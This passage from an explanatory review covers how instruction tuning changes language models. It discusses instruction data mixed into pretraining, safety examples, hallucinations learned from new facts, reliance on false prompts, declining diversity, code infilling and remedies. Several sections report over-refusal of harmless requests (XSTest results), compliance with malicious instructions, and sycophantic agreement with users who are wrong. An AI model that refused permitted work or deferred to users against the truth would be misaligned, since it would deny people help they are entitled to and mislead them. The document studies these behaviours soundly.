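The direction was present in Gemma's base models, but adding it had almost no effect. In Qwen's base models, adding it worked nearly as well as in the instruct versions. Instruction tuning also barely changed the direction in Qwen (cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 between the base and instruct versions) but changed it substantially in Gemma (0.37 to 0.66). Xu attributes this to pretraining data, because Qwen's developers mixed instruction data into pretraining and Gemma's did not.

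The explanation is plausible, but the study can't prove it. It compares only one habit across only three model families, which differ in many other ways. Xu lists Llama 3.1 as a model with no instruction data in pretraining, yet it falls between the other two. The ratings also penalise answers that fail to address the question, so Gemma's low scores may reflect a general inability to answer requests more than anything specific to analogies.

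Controlled experiments are better evidence that instruction data in pretraining matters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two runs that continued from the same partly trained model for the last 50,000 steps of pretraining. One used only natural text, and the other used a mix with 7% instruction data. The second model scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, with similar gains in maths and coding. A gap that large can reorder models on a public leaderboard, so the developers released both versions.

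*OctoThinker* (2025) reports that a model did better in later reinforcement learning when just 1% instruction data was added to its mid-training mixture of web pages and worked reasoning, though the advantage appeared only after 150 to 200 steps. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models pretrained partly on questions and answers made from ordinary text stayed ahead of conventionally pretrained models after both had been instruction-tuned. FineInstructions goes further, training only on instruction-response pairs from the start.

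According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), leading coding models go through mid-training on hundreds of billions of tokens, much of it records of agents at work, before their instruction tuning begins. Chan and colleagues define a base model as one that has had no post-training. By that definition, a model trained on billions of tokens of instructions and responses still counts as a base model if its developer calls that stage pretraining or mid-training.

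If a base model follows instructions after 1,000 examples or a short prompt, that may be because it has already had something close to instruction tuning, which weakens some of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. To address this, Hewitt and colleagues included a version of OLMo whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. It gave much the same results as Llama 2, so their main finding doesn't depend on such data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reduced the problem by using models from before mid-training, although ordinary web text contains plenty of questions with answers.

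Base models are also hard to compare when some have already been trained on instructions. Such a model may score higher on a test than another base model, yet be no better once both have been tuned. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports that tests of the base model didn't reliably predict results after post-training. It therefore compared the candidates after giving each the same instruction tuning.

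## Other changes in behaviour, wanted and unwanted

Instruct models also differ from their base models in what they refuse, which facts they get right, how much they rely on the prompt and how varied their answers are. Instruction tuning causes only some of these differences, since released instruct models have usually had preference training as well. To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, researchers have to tune a base model themselves or use one of the few models, such as OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from every stage of training.

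### Harmful requests and needless refusals

A model that learns only to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from Alpaca and then gave it malicious instructions, such as a request to list ways of making money while breaking the law. Of the first 50 responses they read, 44 were unsafe.

They then made a set of safety examples:

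1. They took 2,000 random questions from an Anthropic dataset in which hired workers had tried to get harmful answers out of a model.
2. GPT-3.5 wrote a safe response to each question, usually a refusal, and the researchers checked the responses by hand.
3. GPT-3.5 also turned each question into an instruction. "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house."

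Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples to the 20,000 general ones and tuned the base model again each time. Only the tuning data changed, so the experiment isolates the effect of instruction tuning. A model that scores harmfulness rated the responses less harmful after just 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

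Models trained on the questions rewritten in the third step complied with harmful instructions less often than models trained on the original questions. When asked whether a hateful claim was true, even the model trained without safety data gave a safe answer, but it would still write an argument for the claim when told to. Asking a model whether a claim is true is therefore a poor test of what it will write when instructed.

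Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 50 prompts from XSTest, which contains safe questions that look unsafe, such as where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of its training data, was needlessly cautious on more than half of the prompts. The researchers suspect that the data contained too few harmless requests that look unsafe. Without them, a model can lower its loss by refusing any request that contains a word like "kill".

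Recent models have the same problem. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3-8B, already an instruct model, on refusals of harmful political requests. After four epochs of one version of the training, the average rate of unsafe responses on a broader set of harmful requests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but needless refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The result isolates the effect of the extra training, not the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

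### Facts the model did not know

The responses in a tuning set often contain facts that the base model never learned in pretraining. Some researchers suspected that training on these facts would teach a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions such as where Paris is located.

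To find out which facts the model already knew, the researchers asked each question with ten different few-shot prompts. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then tuned the base model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each tuned version on other questions. This design isolates the effect of supervised training, but it covers only one task and lacks the variety of an ordinary instruction-tuning set.

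The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. The damage appeared when training continued past that point. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly.

| Facts in the tuning data | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 epochs | Well-known facts, best stopping point | Well-known facts, 50 epochs |
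|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before tuning | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 epochs of training on facts it could not recall beforehand, the model got nearly half of the facts it had reliably recalled wrong. The best training data consisted of facts that the model got right only some of the time, perhaps because training on them gave it practice at recalling facts it could not recall reliably.

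A simple equation fitted the results well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the dataset is unknown facts, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%.

Few developers train for 50 epochs, but later experiments found harm after far fewer. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject. They taught a small Qwen base model about some of these people through continued pretraining, then tuned it on questions. In some runs, all the questions about one kind of fact, such as degree subjects, concerned people who had not appeared in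 that pretraining. After three epochs, the model's accuracy on that kind of fact had fallen by more than half, even for people who had appeared. It also got worse at questions about the real world.

A few unknown facts did more damage when the data contained no known facts of the same kind, so the overall share of unknown facts doesn't fully measure the risk. Dang and colleagues also found that the tuned models gave less attention to the person's name in the question, which would make it harder to retrieve the right fact.

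In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tuned a Qwen 2.5 base model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it had already learned in pretraining and 8,000 it had not. Its accuracy on other facts learned in pretraining rose to 93% as it learned the format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

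Next, they taught the model which country various made-up places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. The model learned all of them, but the realistic names did much more damage to its knowledge of real places. With a million new facts, realistic names lowered accuracy by 39 points and codes by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried names that were partly code. The damage grew steadily as the new names became more similar to real ones inside the base model, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for realistic names.

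This is good evidence against the idea that the model mainly picks up a habit of making things up, because the codes were just as unfamiliar as the names. It seems more likely that new facts interfere with old ones the model stores in a similar way. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece as well. Kaplan and colleagues express this as

Probability of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

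where g gets smaller as the value in brackets gets larger. The margin m is how strongly the model preferred the right answer to the next best one before tuning, η is the learning rate, and d is the number of dimensions in the model's representation of a name. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk but not exact rates. It explains how 10,000 realistic names can do more harm than a million codes.

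Dang and colleagues found that errors spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Similar wording can't be the whole explanation, since the questions about Bergadena had the same wording as those about the codes.

Ordinary instruction data reduces a model's accuracy on known facts less than lists of new facts do. When Kaplan and colleagues tuned the same base model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, this accuracy fell 2.6 points from its starting level, ending 7.4 points below the highest level in any run.

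### False statements in the prompt

Sometimes the prompt contradicts what a model learned in pretraining. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found that when the prompt contained only a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, instruct models went along with it less than base models did, even though instruct models learn to do what users ask. The researchers also tried a short passage that supported the same claim with invented details, such as Messi being drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

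| Model | Bare statement: base | Bare statement: instruct | Passage: base | Passage: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

These are released pairs of base and instruct models, so preference training could be responsible for some or all of the difference. Despite their extra resistance, the instruct models were persuaded nearly every time by two sentences of invented evidence, which is worrying for any system that answers questions from web pages. The models are small, though, and the tests used only facts with one-token answers.

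The researchers also compared attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and found that mostly the same heads mattered before and after tuning. Switching off the five heads that contributed most to carrying the false statement lowered the base Gemma's rate of false answers by 83 percentage points, while switching off random heads in the same part of the network had almost no effect. Tuning seems to adjust how strongly the model uses these heads rather than build a new mechanism, which fits the milder versions of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

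Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, found another way instruct models rely less on earlier text. They asked 15 models to classify nouns as living or nonliving, and repeated each noun four times with other words in between. Base models became much more confident in the correct answer with repetition, whether 1 or 15 other words came between. Most instruct models gained less confidence, and their gains usually faded with distance. Two instruct models were less confident the fourth time than the first. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, base models kept only about 15% of their gain, so most of it came from seeing the earlier answers rather than the repeated word. This study also used released models, some of which had been through preference training.

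### Agreement with the user

A user's opinion can mislead a model in a similar way, through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied it with multiple-choice science questions that the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B could answer reliably. They could make the model prefer a wrong answer on 32.8% of these questions by adding that the user believed it. Models vary a lot. When the user merely disagreed and asked "Are you sure?", Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions, an instruct version of Mistral 7B on 10.7% and one of Gemma 2 9B on 0.8%.

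To find out where the user's opinion enters the model's computation, the researchers ran the model on the same question with and without the opinion. They copied the output of one attention head from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far the model moved back towards the correct answer. They found opinion heads in the earlier layers, which carry the user's stated view, and answer heads in the later layers, which retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give.

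Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on the base model. It has no chat template, and "I" has no fixed referent in its prompts, so they replaced the user's opinion with a plain statement that the answer was, for example, B. They used the same wording for the instruct model. In the table, 0 means that copying a head's output had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the model's original preference.

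| Average effect of one head | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest opinion heads in the instruct model | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Ten strongest answer heads | 0.117 | 0.118 |

Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both models, so the base model already had most of this mechanism. Later training more than doubled the effect of the opinion heads but did not change that of the answer heads. Llama's training included preference training, so the comparison doesn't show whether instruction tuning caused the increase.

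The result also doesn't show that instruct models give in more often. The researchers used only questions on which both models gave in, and they measured each head's effect as a share of the total shift in that model. A larger share could mean that fewer heads transmit the opinion, not that it has more influence overall. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that instruct models reject bare false statements more often than base models.

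### Less varied answers

Instruct models tend to give the same answer repeatedly, even when the user asks for variety. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It chose 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time. When they asked it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it always answered A.

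They measured the error as the total variation distance between the requested distribution and the model's answers:

Distance = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the requested probability of option i and qᵢ is the share of answers that chose it. If a model always answers A in the 70/30 task, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A perfect match scores 0.

GPT-4o's base model isn't public, so Jang and colleagues compared base and instruct versions of open models on five such tasks. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The base models weren't good at these tasks either, and all three failed the two with uneven probabilities for five options.

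With OLMo 2, the researchers could measure each stage separately:

| Stage of OLMo 2 | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Instruction tuning on its own accounts for about 40% of the total increase. To confirm this, the researchers calculated how instruction tuning had changed the weights, then added different multiples of that change to the base model. The distance grew as they added more, reaching 0.410 at 1.25 times the actual change. Other kinds of extra training don't seem to have this effect. Qwen 2.5 Coder, which had continued pretraining mostly on code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the Qwen base model it started from.

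Jang and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4o could describe the distributions it couldn't follow. The distance was only 0.03 when they asked it to write out the probabilities, but the prompt had already stated them, so the model only had to repeat them. A test with 100 questions from American opinion surveys is better evidence, because the model had to estimate the distribution itself. GPT-4o's distance from the real survey results was 0.46 when it answered as 100 imaginary people and 0.22 when it estimated the results directly. Researchers who use models in place of survey participants would do better to ask for the overall distribution.

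A lack of variety also shows in writing style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and compared their continuations with the real ones. They scored each text on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative or persuasive it was. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human writers, differing from the real continuations about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. Most models made the texts more informational and less conversational, and spelled out more explicitly what they were referring to. The instruct version of GPT-3.5 changed fiction the most and left press and academic writing fairly close to what the same model wrote in completion mode.

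The study compared released models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The prompts also differed, because base models simply continued the text, while instruct models tended to summarise it or answer questions in it unless the researchers asked them to continue in the same style. The advantage of base models didn't extend to Czech, for which Milička and colleagues found no base model that worked properly.

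### Code with a gap in the middle

During pretraining, many code models learn infilling, which means writing the missing code between two given pieces. Code editors use it to suggest code as a programmer types. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, found that instruct models are often worse at infilling than their base models but better at completing a function from a written description. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on SAFIM, an infilling test with 17,720 problems in four programming languages, and on the completion version of BigCodeBench.

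| Model | SAFIM: base | SAFIM: instruct | BigCodeBench: base | BigCodeBench: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion weights | 39.6 | 40.2 | 26.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 48.0 | 46.4 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 62.9 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 69.7 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 47.5 | 26.8 | 27.2 | 28.3 |
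| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 60.3 | 23.6 | 38.5 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion | 64.3 | 11.0 | 47.0 | 49.4 |

The loss on SAFIM grew with model size in both families. Chang and colleagues also report large losses for the two smaller DeepSeek models on another infilling test, HumanEval Infilling, but those losses conflict with their count of solved problems, in which the smallest instruct model solved 103 problems that its base model didn't, and the base model solved only 48 that the instruct model didn't.

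Instruct models fail partly because they write too much. The researchers read 50 failed answers from each of several models on each test. On SAFIM, unnecessary code caused 10% of the failures from the 6.7-billion-weight DeepSeek base model and 58% of those from its instruct version. The instruct model may fill the gap correctly but continue past its end, as if a user had asked for a complete program.

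The released pairs can't show how much of this comes from instruction tuning, so Chang and colleagues also tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen base model in two stages, using 75,000 examples and then another 110,000. They tested 12 versions saved along the way. The average infilling score fell from 66.1 before tuning to 64.8 in the first stage and 64.6 in the second. This loss is small, and on SAFIM it is hard to tell apart from noise, since the score there jumped from 37.4 to 48.2 between two successive versions. The evidence is clearer on a test of filling in single lines, where every tuned version scored below the base model's 79.9 and the last scored 77.1.

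Completion results varied widely between tests. The last version's score rose from 35.9 to 59.3 on one test but fell from 39.7 to 27.9 on BigCodeBench. Qwen's own instruct model had improved on BigCodeBench, so instruction tuning doesn't inevitably lower scores there. The drop probably has more to do with the data or the training settings.

### Ways to limit the losses

Some remedies change only the data. To prevent needless refusals, developers can add harmless requests that look harmful, along with helpful answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how the model can write these answers itself. It responds four times to each request, and the developer keeps one response that isn't a refusal. An 8-billion-weight model refused in 17.5% of its attempts, but it refused all four times on 9% of the requests, far more often than if its refusals were random. Those requests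 dropped out of the data. The method therefore leaves out the requests on which the model most needs correcting, and a person or another model would have to answer them.

*SafeSteer* (2026) takes safety behaviour from a teacher model that refuses nearly everything, including harmless requests. The trained models didn't show the same over-refusal on AlpacaEval's harmless prompts, but few of those prompts look harmful, so this is a much easier test than XSTest.

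When training on facts, developers can stop early or remove the facts the model doesn't already know. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy even after 50 epochs. But sorting the facts takes a lot of computation if it requires 170 answers per question, and it is harder still when the facts are scattered through long responses.

Kaplan and colleagues changed the training itself. In self-distillation, they save a copy of the model early in tuning and penalise later versions for drifting away from it:

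Loss = next-token loss + λD

where D measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from those of the saved copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used a similar penalty. In the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, self-distillation cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. Penalising changes to the weights instead of the probabilities worked much less well, and so did LoRA.

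Another method tested was to train only the attention layers and freeze the rest. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept most of what it already knew. This suits a developer who wants to change how a model responds without teaching it new facts. The table shows how both methods performed on Alpaca data.

| Training | Answers preferred in AlpacaEval | Accuracy on known facts |
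|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation gave the best answers and improved on the base model's factual accuracy, probably because the model had learned to answer questions in the expected form. The experiment used one dataset and a very small model, so it needs repeating at a larger scale.

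Variety is harder to restore. Prompts that explained the problem, gave examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning barely helped GPT-4o follow a distribution. For surveys that need a separate answer from each imaginary person, Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and reworded the question from call to call. This reduced the distance from the real results by 21%, far less than asking for the whole distribution at once did.

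Developers can also mix older material into the new training data. Dang and colleagues added a small number of known facts near the end of training and report that this substantially reduced false answers. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models trained on facts about new people quickly forgot facts about the people from pretraining, and repeating the old facts alongside the new ones only partly prevented this. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of InstructGPT's training, which reduced the drops in its scores on standard language tests but didn't eliminate all of them. That stage was reinforcement learning, so the same mixture might work better or worse in instruction tuning.
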